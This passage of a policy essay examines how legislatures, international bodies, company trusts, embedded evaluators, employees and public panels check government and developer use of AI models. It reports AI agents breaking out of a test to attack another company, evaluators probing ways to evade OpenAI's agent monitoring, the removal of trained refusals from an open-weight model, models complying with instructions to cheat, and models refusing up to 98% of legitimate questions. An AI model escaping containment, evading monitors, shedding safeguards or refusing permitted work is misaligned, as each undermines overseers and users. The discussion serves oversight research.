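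Congress also depends on the executive for much of what it knows. Agencies brief the intelligence committees on secret programmes, but the president can limit briefings on the most sensitive covert actions to eight congressional leaders. A senator in the minority can write to the Pentagon, as Elizabeth Warren did about its AI contracts, but normally needs the majority's support to issue a subpoena. Oversight is therefore weakest when the president's party controls both chambers.

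### State laws and federal users

American states have passed AI laws much faster than Congress. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a rise from one state law in 2016 to 131 in 2024. California's law on frontier models normally gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and it protects employees who disclose serious dangers. Each violation can cost up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

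Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to get a person's consent before collecting a scan of their face. A person whose rights the company violates can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the company acted intentionally or recklessly. North Carolina's notice policy lacks this kind of individual right. But the Illinois act exempts state and local agencies, as well as their contractors when working for them.

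State laws restrain federal agencies even less, because states have little power to regulate them. Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition database from pictures on the internet, settled a lawsuit under the Illinois act in 2022. It agreed to stop selling access to most private companies nationwide, and to Illinois police for five years, but it could still sell to federal agencies.

A US state can make some data harder for federal agencies to get by controlling its own records, even though it cannot tell those agencies how to use AI. In 2025 Illinois officials audited Flock Safety, which runs cameras that read number plates, and found that it had given federal border officers access to Illinois data in breach of state law. Flock then paused its pilot programmes with federal agencies.

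The federal government may also override the states. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill, but in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress had not overridden those laws by September 2026, when Gaikwad and colleagues finished their research. They found that the proposals to override them focused on AI development and exempted state procurement, so rules for a state's own agencies would probably remain in force.

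There is a good case for a single national standard. Developers would otherwise have to follow dozens of different laws, and Congress could make the national one stricter. But state laws make developers report to officials whom the federal executive does not control. If a federal law replaced them with a duty to report only to the federal government, developers would send their warnings only to one of their largest customers. Congress could avoid this by preserving states' right to receive the same reports.

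### The United Nations and autonomous weapons

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI. The 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel summarises the evidence on AI's risks and benefits, and the Global Dialogue brings governments and others together to discuss policy. Both deal only with non-military AI, and neither can inspect a government's systems or order it to stop using one. The panel may still help smaller countries, most of which have no equivalent of the UK's AI Security Institute and would otherwise rely on what developers tell them.

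Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, doubts that the UN can do much more. It says the UN generally can't override governments on technology, and that agreeing texts by consensus tends to weaken them to what the least willing country will accept.

This problem is acute in the talks on autonomous weapons, which began in 2014 under a UN convention on conventional weapons. The convention's members, about 128 countries, decide by consensus. If each member independently had a 1% chance of blocking a text, the text would have about a 28% chance of passing (0.99^128). Governments coordinate with their allies, so the true figure could be quite different, but the consensus rule favors any country that prefers no agreement. In September 2026, American and Russian objections were enough to weaken the draft in Geneva.

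The UN General Assembly votes by majority, and in December 2024 it backed further talks on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3. Its resolutions aren't binding, but willing countries could write their own treaty, as they did for landmines in 1997. More than 160 countries joined that treaty, though the United States, Russia and China stayed out. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave it because they feared a Russian attack. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would probably restrain many armies but not those that lead in military AI, and some members might leave when they felt threatened.

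### Building frontier models together

Some researchers want countries to develop frontier models jointly. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose this to "bridge powers" in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. These are countries with good researchers and useful data but too little computing power to compete alone. They estimate that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. A country that depends on American or Chinese models risks losing access or having its data copied, while one that avoids them may fall behind.

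The proposal is for members to share the largest fixed cost, which is training. It projects that the price of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the computer cluster for it will cost over $20 billion. These projections assume that past growth rates continue (2.4 times a year for training runs) and are very uncertain. Members would contribute money, computers, data or staff to a few central sites and receive licences to use the models. The proposal also predicts that the project would attract talent, because 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

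In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed a project led by the United States with its allies and companies. He argued that it could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a technology company or a single country. He also proposed an international agency to certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites. Countries without certification could not import advanced chips. This would give the agency real power, but that power would depend on the few countries that control the chip supply, and they are unlikely to cut off their own access.

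In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht thinks meaningful international arrangements are nearly impossible before a crisis. The United States can regulate its own companies and wants little from other countries on AI. Neither it nor China wants to show inspectors its most valuable models. Governments also disagree about how important AI is and keep changing their minds, so a compromise may be out of date before they sign it. He expects agreements to come out of emergencies and to be narrow, like the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme. He therefore wants experts to prepare short, practical proposals that leaders could adopt in a crisis.

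Chatham House reaches a similar conclusion, but it cites Leicht and repeats several of his arguments, so its agreement adds only a little weight. His case is strongest against treaties that need both Washington and Beijing. The bridge powers' plan needs neither to sign, and it would give its members models as well as restrictions. But Leicht expects the leading powers to treat any attempt to catch up as an attack on their position. Abecassis and colleagues admit that their plan assumes continued access to advanced chips, many of which American companies sell, so Washington could obstruct it without any negotiation.

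The members of even a successful partnership would be governments that want to use its models. Abecassis and colleagues list stronger military capabilities among the benefits of membership. A government with its own frontier model would also no longer need a foreign developer, so it would avoid that developer's usage restrictions and the risk of losing access. Members would use the model the partnership builds and also write the rules for it, the same conflict of roles that already exists inside a single government.

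Having several members would bring some restraint. Abecassis and colleagues expect that a group of countries with different interests would find it harder than a single country to withhold the technology from everyone else. A member might also object if another used the shared model to spy on it. Members have less reason to object to how each treats its own residents, particularly if they all want the same freedom at home. The kind of veto that obstructs the weapons talks could help here by letting one unwilling democracy block a dangerous use. But the proposal favours quick decisions over consensus, so the founders would have to decide which uses need everyone's consent.

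The European Convention on Human Rights shows that governments will sometimes create a body that individuals can use against them. Glukhin could take Russia to an international court without any other country's help. A partnership could likewise let people who are harmed by a member's use of a shared model complain to a tribunal that the member does not control. The founders would have to agree to this before the first model was ready, while they still needed one another's money and computers.

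## Making companies and models answer to people outside government

A developer can give trustees, outside auditors, its own employees or panels of ordinary citizens the power to influence what it sells, without waiting for courts or legislatures to act. It can also train a model to refuse illegal orders, so that the model itself becomes a check. The table compares these options.

| Check | Who chooses it | Strongest power | Has it stopped a government use? |
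|---|---|---|---|
| Company trust or foundation | Mostly its existing members | Replacing the company's directors | No known case |
| Auditors inside the company | The developer | Publishing what they find | No known case |
| Employees | Managers, by hiring them | Refusing to work, or leaving | Google left one military project, but another supplier took over |
| Public panels | The organisers, often by lottery | Proposing rules that the developer may adopt | No known case |
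| A model trained to refuse | The developer, which writes the rules | Refusing a task | Individual requests, but no known programme |

### Trustees and foundations

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five members with no financial stake in the company. They can select and remove some of its directors, a share that grows over time to a majority (Anthropic, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*). In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who advised the company as outside lawyers, describe the trustees as experts in AI and ethics. Anthropic picked the first trustees, and the trustees choose their successors. In January 2026 the Trust announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined it (Anthropic, 2026).

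Anthropic said that directors appointed by the Trust became a majority of its board in 2026, when the pharmaceutical executive Vas Narasimhan joined. This gives the Trust strong power over the company but only indirect power over its contracts. A trustee who objected to a surveillance programme would have to persuade the directors to stop it, or help replace them.

Shareholders may also be able to overrule, change or abolish the Trust, according to AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), which complained that Anthropic had not published the details. Anthropic had said this would take a large supermajority. There is a case for such a rule, since nobody elected the trustees and they could make bad decisions. But it means the Trust is weakest when nearly all the investors oppose what it wants, such as giving up a very profitable government customer.

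OpenAI gives its nonprofit more formal power. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation has appointed all the directors of the business and can remove them. One of its committees can halt the release of a model on safety grounds. But the Foundation received about 26% of the company's shares, so it gains when the business does. Nearly all the Foundation's directors also initially sat on the company's board.

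OpenAI's history shows that formal power over a company can be of little use. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board. A board will struggle to overrule its chief executive and staff on a contract if it can't run the company without them.

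Neither body has publicly blocked a government use. Amodei, not the trustees, argued for Anthropic's two limits in public, and OpenAI signed its Pentagon contract while the Foundation controlled the company. Their missions also don't determine which government uses they should block. Trustees who must serve the long-term benefit of humanity could sincerely conclude that this goal requires a strong American army.

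### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. They would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this might work better than the usual test of a finished model just before release. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, which outsiders can't judge from the model alone. OpenAI later chose Apollo as an evaluator, so Apollo has an interest in the argument, but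 the July incident supports it.

The companies offered evaluators less in negotiations than in public. As recently as 5 October, both were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that trade secrets would leak to rivals. Anthropic replied that that account did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

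Ten days later Anthropic announced terms with METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents. OpenAI followed on 16 November, announcing terms with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes many of Apollo's terms, and Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes METR's terms with Anthropic.

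| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| What they see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| What they don't see | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or trade-secret reasons |
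| Who controls publication | METR, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Apollo, though OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information |
| Reply to a redaction | METR can question it publicly | Apollo can explain how it affects the conclusions |

OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI often approves the individual evaluators and chooses which staff they may speak to. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, one of the evaluators, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the evaluators can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for this kind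 of evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

The rule on conversations matters most for anyone hoping to learn of misuse. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which is useful, but a nervous employee may still prefer to stay silent.

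The evaluators' independence depends partly on who pays them. METR is funded mainly by donations from foundations and individuals, with some money from the UK AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could withstand the loss of a developer's goodwill more easily than a small consultancy could.

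Other evaluators have different interests. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, which belongs to Accenture, a consulting company that sells services to the US government. Goodfire, a commercial company in which Anthropic invested in 2025, now examines OpenAI's models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that this work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings.

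Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doesn't think being funded by donations makes METR independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic can also revoke METR's authority, whereas a bank can't dismiss the supervisors who work inside it, to whom Amodei had compared embedded evaluators. Gyges wrote before Anthropic published the terms, which addressed METR's right to publish but left it without legal power.

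The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports part of this criticism. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. OpenAI gave them more complete records only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. A developer can also affect a report without asking anyone to change it. The two nonprofits stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but they admitted that fear of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

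In October, two embedded evaluators, one from METR and one from Redwood, published the results of three weeks spent trying to evade OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They reported several new weaknesses. METR has also published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, on misalignment in high-stakes settings and on AI that automates AI research. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the part about chemical and biological weapons, but it has less access and can't publish without Anthropic's approval.

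All this work seems to exclude government deployments. OpenAI said its initial assessments focus on models "during training and internal use", which leaves out the Pentagon's use of them. METR can't see Anthropic's customer data, and Anthropic itself can't see customer data on classified networks.

A developer could let evaluators examine more of its government work without showing them any secret files. The evaluators, or a colleague with security clearance, could read its government contracts and report how many limit surveillance and how many give the developer a way to check that limit. They could also test whether the developer gives government customers a model with fewer safeguards than the published one. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that evaluators can currently only ask, warn or publish. But if evaluators published the number of limits that nobody can check, a legislature could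 act on it.

### Google's staff in 2018 and 2026

Employees are the only group outside government known to have forced a developer out of a military AI programme. In 2018 about 4,000 Google workers signed a petition against Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone video, and at least 12 resigned. Google let the contract expire in March 2019 and promised not to build AI for weapons. The Next Web reported that Palantir took over the work, so the Pentagon continued the programme with a different supplier.

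The same tactic failed in April 2026. When news leaked that Google was about to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks, about 600 employees signed a letter urging the company to refuse all classified work. They argued that Google could not otherwise know about harmful uses or stop them. Google signed anyway and told staff it was proud to work with the military. The letter later had around a thousand signatures (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

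The share of staff who signed explains some of the difference. Google's parent company had roughly 85,000 employees in early 2018 and has about 190,000 now, so nearly 5% of staff signed the petition and about 0.5% signed the letter. Some employees may not have signed the letter because they didn't know about the deal. A researcher at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, told Nolan that many colleagues had not heard of it because the company never clearly announced it.

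Organising had also become harder. A former employee who resigned over Maven said Google had responded to the protest by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Layoffs had made workers across the industry more cautious, and some managers hoped AI could replace engineers.

Google also had more to lose by refusing in 2026. The Maven contract was worth only a few million dollars, and Google faced no serious punishment for walking away from it. By April 2026, OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk for rejecting them. Google could tell its staff that refusing would endanger the company and that the Pentagon would get a model elsewhere.

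A general-purpose model weakens employees' leverage in another way. Maven required engineers to build something for the Pentagon, so they could refuse to build it. Gemini already existed, and the people who improve it for schools and offices also improve it for the Pentagon, so they would have to stop working on Gemini altogether to withhold their work from the military.

Pressure still had some effect at OpenAI. Its Pentagon deal led to dissent among staff, a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation. Altman then called the deal "sloppy and opportunistic" and negotiated the stronger surveillance wording of 2 March. Nobody can separate the influence of staff from that of customers. Both groups could criticise specific wording because OpenAI had published it, whereas Google's staff had only a leak to work from.

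A union would make employees harder to ignore. In May 2026 Fortune reported that DeepMind workers in Britain had voted to unionise over military contracts. Workers in a union can raise money, hire lawyers and protect one another better than workers who only sign an open letter. But a union answers to its members, who may want military work for the jobs it brings, and it does not represent the people the army watches or targets.

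### Asking the public

A citizens' assembly tries to represent people who neither work for a developer nor lobby one. Organisers typically send invitations to thousands of randomly chosen households. They then hold a second lottery among those who accept, to select members who match the population by age, sex, region and education. Members hear from experts, discuss the evidence in small groups and vote on recommendations. The second lottery can't fully correct for differences between people who accept the invitation and people who don't, but paying members and covering childcare helps.

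Citizens' assemblies have the most influence when somebody has to respond to them. In 2017, Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the country's constitutional ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee studied the recommendations, and about 66% of voters approved the change in a referendum. AI developers have usually asked for opinions without requiring anyone to follow them.

The best-known exercise of this kind is *Collective Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran in 2023. They recruited about 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population in age, gender, income and location. Participants used a website called Polis to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on other people's proposals. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

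Polis groups people who vote alike, then looks for statements that every group supports. In simplified form, with two groups,

consensus = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

Suppose 800 people belong to group A and 200 to group B. If 90% of A and 20% of B agree with a statement, 76% of all participants support it, but its consensus score is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If 65% of A and 60% of B agree with another statement, only 64% of all participants support it, but it scores 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.39. The method therefore prevents a large group from writing all the rules. It also favours uncontroversial rules, which may not include limits on government surveillance.

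The researchers removed duplicates, reworded the popular statements as principles and trained a small model on them. About half of the principles resembled Anthropic's own. The model did about as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on Anthropic's principles, and showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test. It was a research model, but in 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

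OpenAI ran a later exercise that affected products in general use. In 2025 it asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers to contentious questions and explain their choices. It compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, and found that they mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI's staff drafted changes to the Spec, adopted some and postponed or rejected the rest. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Spec, but outsiders can't easily tell how much these changes affected ChatGPT's behaviour.

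In September 2026, Microsoft AI opened a draft code of conduct for its models to six weeks of public comment. Anyone could respond, so the comments probably came mostly from people with strong views or a professional interest.

In all these exercises the company chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. The questions were mainly about how a chatbot should treat its users, and no exercise is known to have decided whether an army or a police force may use a model. A developer could ask an assembly about such uses, for instance by having members decide what "mass surveillance" should mean in its government contracts. It could promise in advance either to adopt the definition or to publish its reasons for refusing. An assembly of Americans would still leave out foreigners, who are the most likely targets of American intelligence work.

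### Teaching models to refuse

If AI replaces the soldiers and officials who might refuse an unlawful order, a developer could try to design the AI to refuse such orders. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose designing AI agents to obey a broad set of laws even when the people or organizations they act for tell them not to. They warn against "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to those they act for and willing to break the law for them.

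The proposal gives the law priority over instructions. Before acting on a task, an agent considers whether a person who did the same thing would break an important law. If so, the agent refuses, whoever gave the order. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law can impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights, and that governments should be especially careful to use only law-following agents, because a state can do so much harm with obedient ones.

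Developers have published rules that overlap with this idea. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, forbids it to help any person or group seize illegitimate and extreme control over society, even if Anthropic asks it to. Claude is meant to withhold its help as a soldier or official might. To judge legitimacy, it should consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts or elections can still check that power, and whether the person is acting openly. OpenAI's Model Spec says that the company's models should never be used for mass surveillance or persecution.

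A company's rules for its models may not apply where they would matter most. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models and allows for specialised models with different rules. For instance, Anthropic did not build its two disputed limits into the military version of Claude.

Under a different kind of rule in Microsoft AI's draft code, a model must never resist correction or shutdown. This protects people from a model with aims of its own, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that it doesn't settle who gets to correct the model or shut it down. A model can follow both rules by openly declining a task and then letting its operators retrain it or turn it off. An official who controls the training could then remove the refusal, so the refusal's value as a check depends on other people being able to see what the official has done.

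### Do models refuse when they should?

The closest comparison between people and models comes from experiments on cheating. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis and colleagues, 2025), participants told an agent how to report the results of die rolls, and higher reported numbers earned more money. The agents were either people or language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When told to cheat as much as possible, human agents complied in about 25% to 40% of cases, and the language models in roughly 60% to nearly all, depending on the model.

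The models complied less often when they were given a rule against cheating, especially when the rule named the specific act and came with the user's own instructions. A corrupt official would be unlikely to add such a rule. The stakes were tiny and the models are now old, so the rates don't carry over to a coup. But the results are a reason not to assume that a model will refuse at least as often as the person it replaces.

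Models can also refuse too much. EdgeRunner AI, which builds models for soldiers, tested 31 public models and three military ones on questions that a soldier might legitimately ask about subjects such as weapons and terrorism (*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, 2026). US Army veterans wrote the questions. The most cautious model refused 98.2% of them. This supports the Pentagon's complaint that a supplier's safety training can make a model useless for lawful work.

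The same researchers then removed most of the refusals from a military model built on one of OpenAI's open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They did this by altering the internal signals associated with refusing. The share of questions the model answered rose by 66.5 percentage points, while its performance on other military tasks fell by about 2% on average. A government that holds the weights can therefore remove trained refusals with little loss of performance, so training restrains a customer mainly when the developer keeps control of the model.

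Even an accurate model would wrongly refuse many lawful requests if unlawful ones were rare. Suppose an agency sends a model one million requests, of which 100 are unlawful, and the model refuses 90% of the unlawful ones and 0.5% of the lawful ones. It would rightly refuse 90 requests and wrongly refuse about 5,000, so fewer than 2% of its refusals would be correct. The agency would soon want to switch the model off. If each refusal went to a lawyer for review instead, the lawyer would read about 5,090 requests rather than a million and would find 90 of the 100 unlawful ones. The agency would have to let someone outside the office that made the request do the review.

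### The developer as judge

A model's training determines what it treats as lawful or legitimate. Its developer would therefore decide in private how the model interprets a disputed statute, and could change that interpretation for every customer at once. Unlike a court, the developer would not have to give reasons or hear both sides. Emil Michael's democratic objection is stronger here because a trained refusal takes effect in the middle of an operation, with nobody to appeal to.

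O'Keefe and colleagues can reply in part that the legislature writes the laws the model would follow. A company that trains a model to obey surveillance statutes imposes less of its own opinion than one that adds its own ban. But lawyers disagree about whether an agency may analyse purchased location data, and the developer would have to choose how the model handles such cases.

The developer could reduce its own discretion by copying a rule for soldiers. Under military law, soldiers are generally expected to obey orders but refuse manifestly unlawful ones, such as an order to shoot prisoners. A model with the same rule would do disputed work, perhaps after recording its doubts, and refuse only where hardly any honest lawyer would defend the order. It would work with purchased location data but refuse to fabricate evidence against an opposition candidate. This rule would protect ordinary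 people less, but a government could more easily accept the model's refusals. That acceptance also matters to the supplier, because the D.C. Circuit has held that training a model to refuse can count as manipulating it.

Refusal also leaves the decision with people. If a model won't draw up a list of journalists to arrest, officials can still do it themselves, but they need more staff. This restores the older check without letting the model decide the outcome. The reply is convincing while agencies still have people who can do the work, and will weaken if those people leave. It also doesn't cover a base under drone attack, where there is no time to find a person to take over from the model.

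Law-following has a more basic problem in countries where the law itself is used to repress people. The Moscow court that fined Nikolay Glukhin for his cardboard figure was applying a Russian statute, and a model that followed Russian law might have helped the police find him. The developer could add human rights treaties to the laws the model follows, or add a rule against helping anyone take power illegitimately. Both would protect more people, but they would require more judgement about which governments and laws deserve obedience. That would give the developer back some of the discretion that law-following was meant to remove.

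Outsiders can at least check how a developer uses that discretion. The developer can publish the rules and its test results, and invite an assembly to comment on the hardest cases. Evaluators with access to the training could also look for hidden exceptions, such as unconditional obedience to one official. Apollo's related work at OpenAI examines whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developers and whether monitoring would detect such subversion. To protect the public from the developer as well, evaluators would have to look for loyalties the developer had deliberately built into the model, and would need the right to publish their findings.
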